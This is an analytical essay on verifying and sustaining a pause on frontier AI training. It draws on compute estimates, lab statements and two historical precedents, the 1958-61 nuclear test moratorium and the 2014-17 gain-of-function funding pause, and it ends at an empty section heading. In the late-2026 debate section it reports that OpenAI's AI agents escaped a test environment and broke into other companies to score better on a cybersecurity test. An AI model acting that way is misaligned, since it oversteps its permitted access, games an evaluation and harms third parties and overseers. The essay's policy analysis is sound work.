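# Could a pause on frontier AI training be verified, and would it hold?

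## What a pause on frontier training would have to achieve

A pause on frontier AI training would halt the computations that produce the most capable AI models, either for a set time or until some condition is met. People who favour a pause mainly want to give researchers time to learn how to control these models, and governments and the public time to adjust to them. Because rival companies and states build these models, anyone who stops can't simply assume that the others have stopped too. Verification is whatever gives one party justified confidence that another is keeping the rules.

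The idea of a pause became widely known in 2023, when the signers of an open letter asked AI companies to pause their largest experiments. In 2026 the heads of several leading companies took up a milder version they call pacing, which means slowing the arrival of more capable AI without necessarily stopping all training.

### What a training run is and what it uses

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a large set of numbers called parameters. In training, chips process enormous quantities of text and other data and repeatedly adjust the parameters to improve the model's predictions. Post-training is further training after this main run, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the chips adjust its parameters to favour whatever scored well. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. A frontier training run is the computation that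 produces or substantially improves one of the most capable models of its time.

A pause is hard to check in large part because training and inference can run on the same chips. A company that has stopped training will still have halls full of hardware busy running its existing models for revenue.

Frontier training needs chips, electricity, data and skilled staff. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of over 500 systems, found that in early 2025 the leading ones had more than 100,000 AI chips, used hardware worth billions of dollars and drew as much power as a medium-sized city. *Trends in AI* (2026), a running set of estimates from the non-profit research institute Epoch AI, lists SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, as the largest known AI data centre, with the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Sites on this scale draw around a gigawatt, enough for roughly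 a million American homes, and take about two years to build. Outsiders have some hope of counting chips and measuring power use, but data and staff are harder to track because data fits on disks and engineers can work anywhere.

Two units recur in any discussion of limits. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing power equal to one H100, which performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, the format in which developers have mostly trained. (Epoch AI compares chips on shorter 8-bit numbers, at which Nvidia rates the H100 twice as fast, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains. A developer that trained entirely in 8-bit arithmetic could finish in about half the times given below.)

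Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, so a large run gets perhaps 40% of the advertised speed. The total is then the number of chips, times operations per second, times 0.4, times the length of the run in seconds. For 100,000 H100s running for 90 days:

100,000 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Epoch AI's largest figure for a training run is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's AI company. By the same calculation, a run of that size would take almost five months on 100,000 H100s and ten days on Colossus 2.

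Runs in late 2026 are almost certainly larger, but the evidence for how much larger is thin. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum post, estimates 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the biggest models of 2026, probably including Anthropic's Mythos 5. Epoch AI finds that the compute behind frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If the very largest runs had kept to that rate since Grok 4, they would now be near 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The two figures differ by a factor of about four because developers don't publish their compute, even though they are under no treaty and have no special reason to hide it.

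The final training run is also only part of the work of developing a model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* points out that GPT-5's final run took less compute than GPT-4.5's, but that OpenAI probably spent more on developing GPT-5 when experiments are included. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A pause that stopped only the large final runs would let the experiments continue, and how much of that work to prohibit is a separate question.

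The way chip ownership is distributed helps a verifier in some ways. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI had around 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, up from 103,000 two years earlier. OpenAI rents nearly all of them. Anthropic also relies mostly on cloud companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). The cloud companies' own records and bills therefore show much of the computing power available to each lab. Five cloud companies held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Chips are also concentrated by country. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of global AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

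Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that frontier developers probably use less than half of the world's AI chips. Monitoring only those developers would therefore miss most of the chips.

### Who stops, and on whose orders

People who argue about "a pause" often have different things in mind, and the difference matters more than the shared word suggests.

A company can pause its own training within hours, without anyone's permission. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said a security incident in July 2026 had forced the company to pause its model training. Outsiders cannot confirm such a pause unless the company gives them access, and competitors keep training.

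A government can impose a pause on every developer in its territory. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, sketches a simple version in which companies could use their compute only for inference for outside customers and would have to leave the rest idle. This would stop frontier training while letting companies keep earning revenue. The group thinks the US government could do something like this now with almost no preparation, and that embedded auditors would be enough to enforce it. If the penalties were harsh, whistleblower interviews and protections might be enough. Companies could still generate and store training data during the pause for later use, which the group considers one of the plan's biggest weaknesses.

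A pause by the United States alone would preserve its lead only until China caught up. The AI Futures Project puts that lead at four to eight months in raw capability. But it estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because Chinese developers learn much from American models and would have less to learn from during a pause.

States can also agree on a pause among themselves, which could gain years or decades. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of training and restrict dangerous AI research, while leaving people free to use current, safe applications. Verification is a key part of their proposal because the parties do not trust one another.

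Verification is harder when the party that might cheat is a state. A company cheating its own government must fool auditors in a country whose police and courts are against it, whereas a state can tamper with chips, instruct its cloud companies to lie and put a data centre on a military base. The AI Futures Project therefore expects an international agreement to need checks built into the hardware, such as taps on data-centre networks. If these aren't ready in time, it thinks each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a while.

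### Seeing a violation, and staying in

Whether a pause works depends on whether the parties could detect a violation, and whether they would keep to the pause even if they could detect one.

Defection means resuming the paused activity, openly or in secret, while others still refrain. The labs' position resembles a prisoner's dilemma, which is how Axios described it in July 2026. Suppose two developers would each prefer both pausing to both racing. Each would do best by continuing while the other paused, and worst by pausing alone. If neither can see what the other is doing, each has reason to continue, and both end up racing.

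Verification would solve only part of the problem. Some developers would gladly stop if they were sure the others had stopped too, and they defect out of fear. Good verification could be enough for them. Others want to get ahead, and verification won't deter them unless being caught brings penalties. A pause among developers of the first kind is mainly a technical problem. It is hard to tell in advance which kind a developer is, and a developer can change from one to the other when its government or finances change.

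The AI Futures Project says that once all companies trust the same risk assessments, their dilemma becomes a repeated one, in which each can slow down a little and see whether the others follow. It adds that this arrangement would be fragile, because one defector could restart the race.

Breakout time is how long a violator would need to finish a forbidden training run after starting to cheat. It determines how often inspectors need to visit. If a run takes five months, quarterly inspections have a fair chance of catching it. If it takes ten days, inspectors on that schedule would usually arrive after the model was finished, when someone could already have copied the file.

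Breakout time depends mainly on the hardware a country already has. A country with no large data centre would first have to build one, which takes about two years at gigawatt scale. Huawei's centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, or roughly 105,000 H100-equivalents. By the calculation above, a training run the size of Grok 4's would take four to five months there, and a run ten times larger would take almost four years. Colossus 2 could finish the larger run in about fourteen weeks. Developers can spread a run over several sites, so the times for a whole country would be shorter than these single-site figures.

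The time needed for a training run of fixed size would also shrink if companies kept building data centres during a pause. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. If construction continued at that rate, the time the largest site needed for the same run would halve every seven months. The AI Futures Project calls the idle or diverted chips "dry tinder" because the longer an agreement lasts, the more hardware is available to whoever leaves it first, and the faster AI could advance after it collapses. So a pause that limits training but allows this construction becomes harder to maintain the longer it lasts.

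### Where the debate stands in late 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score better on a cybersecurity test. A week later, employees of the companies that build frontier models published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, including that of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). By the next day it had over 1,200, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

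The signers supported being able to pause, but they did not call for a pause or agree to one. They asked the US government to support an international effort on the "technical and governance tools" needed for deliberate pacing. OpenAI was similarly careful in its endorsement, which thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, saying that the world would need to slow the advance "at some point in the future".

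Amodei has gone furthest among the company heads. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and the July incident showed what a more capable swarm of agents might do. The essay set out steps for companies, for democracies together and for the world. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Amodei regards as the key to making any commitment on pace verifiable. Altman and Musk later endorsed the essay, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China* (2026).

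In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. It rejected stopping or pausing development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because it held that authoritarian states must not get there first.

Then, on 6 December, Amodei wrote that neither Anthropic nor the US industry should pause unilaterally, but that they should join a "truly global, verifiable pause that included China". International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026) quotes the statement at length. The two statements can be reconciled if the main objection to a pause is that the other side would keep going, since a verified global halt would remove that objection. Amodei rated the chances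 of such a pause as "very low" and emphasized how difficult it would be to sustain. Amodei's doubt was more about whether the parties would stay in the pause than about whether anyone could catch them cheating.

Amodei acknowledged in the September essay that critics have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture for advocating AI regulation, meaning that an established company shapes the rules to protect itself from competitors. The charge has some force against a pause, which would preserve the companies' ranking on the day it began, but less against compliance checks, which would apply first to the established companies' own data centres.

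Fear of a one-sided halt is more prominent in the companies' own arguments. Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead in AI and could squander their large advantage in computing power. The AI Futures Project concludes instead that the United States could halt for a while, use the time to secure its laboratories against theft, and speed up again if China drew close. Its members are divided on whether to begin aggressive pacing immediately or wait until AI can fully automate software engineering.

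Another camp wants to change the choice countries face by making a mutual slowdown verifiable. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (amodo) argues that verification technology could let both countries slow down without naive trust, and cites nuclear agreements as the precedent. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July on a plan that also relies on a "verified slowdown" between the two countries, with development stretched over perhaps a decade.

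Much of this depends on China. Amodei expects China to slow itself somewhat because the Communist Party will see AI as a political threat at home, and he expects export controls and better security at American laboratories to slow it further. That is a rival executive's interpretation of Chinese motives, and it describes a country acting in its own interests, without any agreement. The American and Chinese governments have begun to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei's November essay welcomes, but a hotline does not limit anyone's training.

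## The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958, and none of them tested again until September 1961. As in the proposed AI pause, rivals halted work they thought vital, and each suspected that the other side might continue in secret. They signed no agreement and admitted no inspectors. The US government has since released many of its papers from those years, but the Soviet record is much thinner, so most of what follows about Soviet motives is what Americans inferred at the time.

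### Separate promises

By the late 1950s, people in many countries feared fallout, the radioactive dust from nuclear explosions in the open air. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 atmospheric tests by the three nuclear powers between 1953 and 1958. A test ban also promised to slow the arms race, because weapon designers could not fully trust a new design until they had tested it.

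On 31 March 1958 the Soviet government announced that it was stopping its tests. It called on the United States and Britain to do the same and kept the right to resume if they did not. McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, a study for the American research organisation CNA, points out that the timing suited the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of tests when the United States was about to begin one. The Soviet side therefore lost little by stopping and made the Americans look like the ones who refused. President Eisenhower was furious. He let the American series, Hardtack I, go ahead, and he had the Atomic Energy Commission, which built and tested the weapons, add more explosions in case he later announced a halt.

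Eisenhower's advisers disagreed about whom a halt would favour. The Defense Department expected a military loss, while his science adviser, James Killian, argued that a freeze favours the country that is ahead. A conference of Western and Soviet scientists in Geneva that summer made a halt thinkable by concluding that a network of monitoring stations could detect most tests. The day after it ended, Eisenhower offered to withhold American tests for one year from the start of treaty talks on 31 October, unless the Soviet Union tested (Eisenhower, 1958, *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*). He would then renew the suspension a year at a time if wider disarmament talks were making progress and an inspection system was working, though nobody ever built one.

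Everyone then hurried to test before the start date. The Americans ran a second series, Hardtack II, in Nevada until 30 October. The Soviet Union had agreed to the talks but not to Eisenhower's halt. It dropped its own March suspension, carried out 17 tests in September and October, and set off two more on 1 and 3 November, after the Americans and British had stopped. In *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, Eisenhower (1958) declared that these tests freed the United States from its offer, but that it would keep the suspension "for the time being". The moratorium therefore started with something close to a violation, which the United States chose to overlook. An AI pause announced in advance would give developers the same reason to hurry their largest training runs.

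The promises loosened further in 1959. The United States and Britain extended their suspensions to 31 December. Time reported that the Soviet government said it would not resume testing until another country did, which left the Americans to take the bad publicity of going first. At home, Governor Nelson Rockefeller of New York wanted to resume underground testing and Senator Hubert Humphrey wanted to extend the suspension for another year, according to Time's *The Atom*. Eisenhower took neither course. On 29 December he announced that the moratorium would lapse in two days and that the United States considered itself "free to resume" (Eisenhower 1959, *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*). He promised only to give notice first, and said that weapons research and "laboratory-type experimentation" would continue.

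For its last twenty months, the moratorium depended on a conditional statement from each government, and the American one amounted to a promise to give warning before testing. It held mainly because neither government wanted to be blamed for ending it.

### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

Instruments can detect a nuclear explosion in the open air from its sound and radioactive debris. An explosion deep underground may leave little evidence except a tremor, and the Soviet Union had many natural tremors. The dispute over verification was therefore mostly about how small an underground explosion instruments could distinguish from an earthquake, and how often inspectors would have to visit a site to check.

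The Geneva scientists had proposed 170 control posts, stations equipped with seismographs and other sensors. They expected the network to detect atmospheric explosions of one kiloton or more, the energy of a thousand tons of TNT, and 90 percent of underground explosions of five kilotons or more. They left open who would staff the posts and who would decide whether a suspicious tremor justified an inspection.

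The plan lasted about four months. In January 1959 Killian told Eisenhower that new data from Hardtack II's underground shots put the threshold nearer 20 kilotons than five. The Air Force office that tracked foreign tests also believed that small earthquakes were much more common than the Geneva scientists had assumed, so inspectors would have to make more visits to check unexplained tremors. By July, Killian's successor, George Kistiakowsky, was telling Eisenhower that the Soviet Union had about 1,715 tremors a year as strong as a half-kiloton explosion. Unless inspectors examined all of them, he argued, they had a negligible chance of catching even one of a series of tests below five kilotons.

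Much of this was wrong because the Air Force had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, as Burr and Montford explain. Soviet scientists rightly challenged the figures, but the work was so secret that years passed before a new review exposed the mistake. In January 1959 Soviet negotiators refused to discuss the new data and treated it as a diversion. The Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, feared that they would see "a breach of faith". The Soviet side agreed to technical talks only in November, and its experts disputed the American evidence there. This is an awkward precedent for anyone designing AI verification, since a technical error by the side demanding inspections did diplomatic damage and secrecy delayed its correction.

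The second technical worry was muffling. If a bomb goes off in a large enough cavity, the pressure has spread out by the time it reaches the rock, and a much weaker tremor escapes. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a defence research organisation, had worked out the theory. Kistiakowsky's briefing put the possible reduction at a factor of 200, which would make a 100-kiloton test look like half a kiloton. But muffling a ten-kiloton test would take a cavity of about a million cubic metres, a sphere some 125 metres across, at an estimated cost of two to four million dollars. The scientist who reviewed the idea for the government doubted that it was practical but admitted that it had survived severe theoretical scrutiny. Eisenhower came away thinking that controlling underground tests "appeared impossible".

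Eisenhower's officials disagreed about how reliable verification had to be. Christian Herter, who succeeded Dulles as secretary of state, would accept an imperfect system if it made cheating risky, and he reported that Eisenhower wanted only "a reasonable level of deterrence". John McCone, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, was uneasy with that standard. Conservative senators, whose votes any treaty would need, insisted on a foolproof system.

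The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, saw inspectors as spies. He had some grounds, because Eisenhower openly valued inspection as a way of getting "qualified observers" into a closed country. Khrushchev admitted in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet position was. Any visit that reassured Washington could therefore also have exposed Soviet weakness. The same conflict between verification and secrecy arises with data centres.

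In February 1960 the Americans tried to get around the problem by proposing a ban on all tests in the atmosphere and under water, tests in space as far out as monitors could reach, and underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75, which they estimated at about 19 or 20 kilotons. The Soviet government accepted on condition that both sides also stopped smaller underground tests, without verification, while their scientists did joint research on detection. It wanted this unverified halt to last four or five years, and Eisenhower agreed to a shorter period. The two sides were now closer to agreement than they had ever been, but they still had to settle how long the unverified halt would last and how many inspections each country would accept. Both questions were to go to a summit in Paris in May.

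### Experiments below the line

In June 1959 two designers at the Los Alamos laboratory reported that some American bombs might not be safe. *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987) describes the episode from inside the laboratory. A nuclear weapon contains ordinary high explosive, which compresses the nuclear material. A safe design produces no nuclear yield if an accident sets off that explosive at a single point. New calculations suggested that the result depended heavily on which point it was, which cast doubt on four weapon systems that had entered service the year before. The military halted some production and restricted handling. The normal remedy was to redesign and test, but the United States had stopped testing under the moratorium.

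Los Alamos proposed a way round this, called hydronuclear experiments. Staff would explode a weapon's components with most of the nuclear material removed, beginning with so little that no chain reaction could occur. They would then add material in small steps until they detected the first signs of a chain reaction, and stop below an agreed ceiling. From the results they could estimate how the full weapon would behave in an accident.

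Nobody had decided whether the moratorium allowed hydronuclear experiments. The governments had never defined a test, and Thorn and Westervelt note that nobody had officially defined a nuclear explosion either. The director of Los Alamos wanted assurance that the president understood the full implications of the experiments. On 18 December 1959 McCone advised Eisenhower to approve the series, with a ceiling of one pound of high-explosive equivalent. The public statement referring to laboratory-type experimentation followed on 29 December. On 31 December Los Alamos received word that the president had approved and that such an experiment was "not a nuclear weapon test".

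The first hydronuclear experiment took place on 12 January 1960. Los Alamos carried out 35, at first in holes 50 to 100 feet deep, and the Livermore laboratory did a smaller number in Nevada. Most released far less energy than the ceiling allowed. The largest release, in June 1961, was equivalent to four-tenths of a pound of TNT, less than a twenty-millionth of the five kilotons that the Geneva network was supposed to detect. The government prepared an announcement in case it needed one, but otherwise kept quiet. Few people outside the laboratories noticed the programme until Kistiakowsky mentioned it in his memoirs in 1976.

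McDonnell thinks the experiments violated at least the spirit of the moratorium. Thorn and Westervelt argue that they could contribute essentially nothing to new weapon designs of the modern type, and Herbert Scoville, a prominent opponent of testing, later agreed that they were not bomb tests. This defence is fairly good on weapon development. But the experiments also rebuilt a testing team that had scattered within a year, which Thorn and Westervelt count as a benefit when full testing resumed.

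More troubling, the United States later raised the ceiling. In August 1961 Glenn Seaborg, McCone's successor, suggested that the Soviet Union might be running laboratory tests under a much looser limit, and asked for a higher American one. The *Memorandum of Minutes of the 490th Meeting of the National Security Council*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, records that President Kennedy allowed explosions of up to one ton, roughly two thousand times the original ceiling. At the same meeting another adviser passed on Khrushchev's remark that "it all depends on what you mean by testing". Neither side could see what the other was doing at this scale, and the United States loosened its limit merely because it suspected that the Soviet Union was using a looser definition. An AI pause that exempted small experiments could loosen in the same way.

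### How it came apart

France, which had made no pledge to stop testing, exploded its first atomic bomb in the Algerian desert in February 1960. As Time reported the wording of the Soviet pledge, this would have released the Soviet government from it. The Soviet government did not resume testing for another eighteen months, so the French test looks more like an excuse than a cause.

The loss of the Paris summit did more harm. On 1 May 1960 Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory. The summit collapsed, ending the best chance of settling the two remaining questions. That July the Soviet negotiators offered three inspections a year, while the Americans and British wanted 20.

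Kennedy had privately promised during the 1960 campaign to honour any moratorium he inherited, and in the spring of 1961 his negotiators offered to accept as few as 12 inspections. But pressure to resume testing was growing, including from the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the weapons laboratories. Robert Komer, one of Kennedy's staff, argued that the strongest military case for testing was the growing risk of hidden Soviet tests, not what Americans would learn from their own. Defense Secretary McNamara made a similar point that July in *Letter From Secretary of Defense McNamara to the President’s Adviser on Disarmament*, writing that three years had in the past been long enough for one or even two new generations of weapons.

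In June Kennedy met Khrushchev in Vienna. Khrushchev threatened Western access to Berlin and would not accept more than three inspections. Back home, Kennedy told congressional leaders that the question now was how to leave the talks so that the Soviets seemed responsible. A scientific panel led by the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky saw no urgent need to test. On 8 August Kennedy nevertheless told the National Security Council that "we should clearly resume testing fairly soon". He saw the United Nations as the main obstacle, and his advisers were thinking of resuming in 1962.

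The Americans therefore began to prepare discreetly. In *Memorandum from Bundy to Seaborg, August 8*, Bundy asked the Atomic Energy Commission for a list of stand-by measures on behalf of the president, who did not want to be seen ordering them. Seaborg replied in *Letter from Seaborg to Bundy, August 10* with a paper ranking the possible preparations by the risk that the public would find out.

Soviet preparations were much further along. The Office of the Historian's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961) gives the view of US intelligence agencies a week after the first explosion. They believed that Soviet leaders had expected the Americans to resume first and take the blame. When the Americans did not, the Soviet leadership decided, probably in late July, to go ahead at sites where contingent preparations had been under way "for many months". The agencies saw military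 motives, above all work on missile defence, and a political one, since Western governments were standing firm over Berlin and other displays of strength had failed to move them. The CIA's *Current Intelligence Weekly Summary* (1961) of 31 August put the political motive first, linking the decision to Khrushchev's concern that his chances of winning concessions on Berlin were shrinking.

Kennedy probably did not expect a Soviet test series in the autumn of 1961, since he had planned his own for 1962 and his negotiator was still presenting new proposals in Geneva in late August. In April the intelligence agencies had judged secret Soviet testing unlikely because the political damage from exposure would be too great, and the head of the CIA had told Kennedy that detecting a small test would be "a matter of luck". Both judgements concerned secret tests, not an open return to testing. According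 to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, the government learned of the Soviet announcement shortly before Moscow broadcast it on the evening of 30 August, and was already drafting a reply. In a note attached to Kennedy's *Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests* (1961), the White House complained that the Soviet Union had resumed "without warning but after a great deal of preparation".

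The first Soviet explosion came on 1 September, and American acoustic sensors detected it almost at once. The Soviet Union carried out 45 tests in 65 days. Fourteen exceeded a megaton, the energy of a million tons of TNT. The weapons scientist John Foster gives these figures in his foreword to Ogle's *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1985). The largest test, on 30 October, was about 50 megatons, though Foster gives 63.

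The United States responded quickly, but its first test was small. On the evening of the Soviet announcement, Seaborg (1961), in *Letter from Seaborg to Bundy, August 30*, estimated that his agency could fire an underground shot in one or two weeks. There would be no time to install proper instruments, so the shot would show only whether the device went off. A planned series would take four or five weeks. Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September and hoped the first explosion would be bigger than the first Soviet one, which the Americans estimated at 100 to 150 kilotons. The first American test, on 15 September, yielded 2.6 kilotons.

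The United States did not resume atmospheric tests until 25 April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union resumed testing. This was partly because it had dismantled most of its testing infrastructure in Nevada and the Pacific, and Foster called the return "technically agonizing". But Kennedy also chose to wait. Seaborg (1961), in *Letter from Seaborg to President Kennedy, October 10*, reported that crews could be ready to explode bombs hung from balloons in ten days to two weeks. Kennedy was reluctant to be publicly associated with atmospheric tests, and he made one last attempt at a treaty in April before he let the series begin.

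### Why it ended

McDonnell attributes the collapse to three changes among American officials. They came to think that they could lose their advantage in a halt, they lost interest in the long-term goal, and they stopped believing that cheating would be hard to hide. He calls the last change arguably the most important.

The difficulty of verification is a good explanation of why the governments never turned the moratorium into a treaty, but a weaker one of why it ended. The Soviet government announced that it would resume testing and then did so in the atmosphere, where existing sensors detected it immediately. Perfect seismographs would not have prevented this. Soviet leaders also seem unlikely to have acted out of fear that the Americans were secretly testing. If the American estimate is right, they had been waiting for the Americans to resume openly, and hoping for it.

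Better detection might have helped indirectly. If the US government had been confident that it could detect hidden tests, it would have felt less pressure to resume testing and might have accepted a treaty in 1960. A treaty's formal obligations would have been harder to abandon than a press statement, but it is hard to know how much they would have influenced Khrushchev in the summer of 1961.

Soviet incentives explain more of the decision to resume testing. The Soviet Union was behind. A Soviet diplomat complained that September that his country had conducted 70 tests against more than a hundred American ones, and the true American figure was closer to 200. A freeze favors the side that is ahead, and the longer it lasts, the more the other side gains by breaking it. Khrushchev also mentioned pressure from his military. The Berlin crisis that summer then provided the occasion. Months of preparation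 at the test sites suggest that the military had wanted to test before the crisis began, and the crisis probably tipped a decision that was already close. This reading doesn't explain why the weaker side proposed the halt at all, a long-standing question that McDonnell also raises. American analysts at the time guessed that the Soviet Union saw the halt as an easy way to keep other countries from getting the bomb.

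Unequal readiness made leaving the moratorium more attractive, because a country that could carry out 45 tests before its rival managed a proper series had much to gain from surprise. But the gain was limited. In December 1961 American and British experts still judged that the United States was ahead overall, and that the Soviet Union would take two or three years to overtake it if the Americans did no atmospheric tests. The slow American response was embarrassing and expensive, but the United States had time to recover. There might be less time to recover from a broken AI pause if the first party to leave could complete a large training run in weeks.

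The moratorium ended chiefly because one party came to prefer testing and had prepared well enough to benefit from going first. The dispute over verification had already left little to restrain it.

### Three inspections or seven

Treaty talks continued after the tests resumed, and new research strengthened the case for an agreement. Project Vela, an American research programme on detection, found in 1962 that the Soviet Union had fewer small earthquakes than the Americans had feared. The Americans lowered their demand from between 12 and 20 inspections a year to between eight and ten. Khrushchev had withdrawn his offer of inspections in late 1961, but he renewed it a year later at two or three. He believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had suggested about that number, but Dean and his interpreter denied it.

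In New York in January 1963, the Soviet Union offered two or three inspections and the United States asked for eight to ten, although the dispute is usually remembered as three against seven. Kennedy had authorised his chief negotiator to settle for five, but the Soviet negotiators would not go above three. In March Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he "would add not a single one".

The number of inspections affected the chance of catching a secret test. In 1960 the Americans estimated that roughly a hundred Soviet tremors a year above their proposed threshold would go unidentified. If ten of these were secret tests and inspectors chose sites at random, three visits would have had about a 27 percent chance of finding at least one test, seven about 53 percent, and twenty about 90 percent. Intelligence about which tremors looked suspicious would raise all three figures, and so would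 the lower earthquake count. Whether a one-in-four risk would deter a government from cheating depends on the consequences it expects if caught, and the negotiators had no answer to that. Burr and Montford doubt that a compromise on the number of inspections would have been enough, since the two sides also disagreed about how inspections should work.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union eventually agreed on a test ban by leaving out underground tests, which they could not verify. In July 1963 Khrushchev proposed banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, an idea the Americans had raised several times, and negotiators in Moscow completed the text within days. The three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August. Each could monitor compliance from outside the others' territory, so the treaty needed no inspectors. They stopped testing in the atmosphere,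 but underground tests became routine and weapons development continued. France and China refused to sign and went on testing in the atmosphere for years. A comparable AI pause would restrict only what satellites and power meters can detect. It might last, but much of the research could continue undetected.

The treaty also allowed a party to withdraw if "extraordinary events" endangered its supreme interests. The Senate would probably have rejected it without that clause. After 1961 the Joint Chiefs would not accept another halt unless the United States could resume testing quickly, so the country kept ships, aircraft, laboratories and a dedicated staff ready for atmospheric tests. It maintained them until 1993, at a cost of $1.6 billion to $3 billion, and never used them for a test.

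## The US pause on gain-of-function research, 2014 to 2017

Gain-of-function research changes an organism so that it gains a new ability or gets better at an existing one. Most of this work is routine in microbiology, and the controversy is about the small part that could make a virus more contagious or deadly to people.

In October 2014 the US government stopped funding some gain-of-function research, and it did not lift the pause until December 2017. It had no rival to monitor, and the laboratories needed its money, so it should have found compliance much easier to check than the nuclear powers did. Even so, in the best-documented case, officials took almost two years to ask for a missing report.

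### From bird flu to a funding halt

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advises the US government on risky biological research. According to its *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), the controversy began when two groups showed that a few engineered mutations let H5N1 bird flu spread between mammals through the air. The board had to advise on whether journals should print the details. It ran into legal and practical obstacles to redacting them and eventually recommended publishing revised versions of the papers in full. Flu researchers voluntarily suspended such experiments in 2012, much as geneticists had paused recombinant DNA work in the 1970s. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) then wrote rules for deciding which of these flu experiments to fund.

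Supporters of the experiments argue that if scientists know which changes would make a wild virus dangerous to people, health officials can recognise the danger early and prepare. Critics reply that an accident could start the pandemic the research is meant to prevent. In Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch worried more about human mistakes than engineering failures, because a worker who leaves the building infected spreads a virus better than a leak would.

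In the summer of 2014, federal laboratories had accidents with anthrax and bird flu. The accidents suggested that even the most respected laboratories were less safe than people had assumed, though neither involved a gain-of-function experiment. The White House announced the pause on 17 October.

### What the government stopped, and what it only requested

The U.S. government (2014) said it would release no new funding for projects "reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more able to cause disease in mammals or to spread between them through the respiratory route. SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses. Officials chose these viruses because they threaten human health and could cause a pandemic.

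Whether the rule covered an experiment therefore depended on what a scientist could reasonably expect before doing it, not on its purpose or result. The Congressional Research Service (CRS), which briefs members of Congress, mistakenly described the rule as covering projects whose *intent* was to enhance a virus.

In November, the U.S. government (2014) clarified the pause's scope in a list of frequently asked questions. The pause covered all influenza viruses, not just the most dangerous strains, but it did not cover computer modelling or work on isolated genes that produced no infectious virus. Researchers could also keep testing natural viruses and tracking flu outbreaks, unless they expected the work to enhance a virus.

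The halt applied to federal funding, not to the research itself. Work under federal contracts stopped. NIH (the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research) pays out grants in yearly instalments, and work under those grants was subject only to a voluntary pause until the next instalment came due. Officials also "encouraged" laboratories without federal money to pause, but those laboratories could lawfully refuse. The halt also applied to any foreign laboratory that relied on American funds. Ron Fouchier, a virologist in the Netherlands whose bird flu work had helped start the controversy, had proposals approved before the pause and then put on hold.

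The head of a funding agency could grant an exception by determining in writing that the research was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". Investigators applied through the agency's staff, who forwarded the cases they thought might qualify. The same agency therefore chose which research to fund, and decided whether the pause covered it and whether to exempt it.

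The government planned to finish in under a year, with six months for advice and three for writing a new policy. The pause lasted 38 months, of which the advisers took about nineteen and the rest went on turning their advice into rules. Delay did not end the pause, because it had no expiry date and ran until the government adopted a new policy, so the burden of delay fell on the scientists who wanted to resume. Eisenhower's nuclear test moratorium did have an expiry date, and the American commitment weakened whenever diplomats were slow.

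### Twenty-one projects

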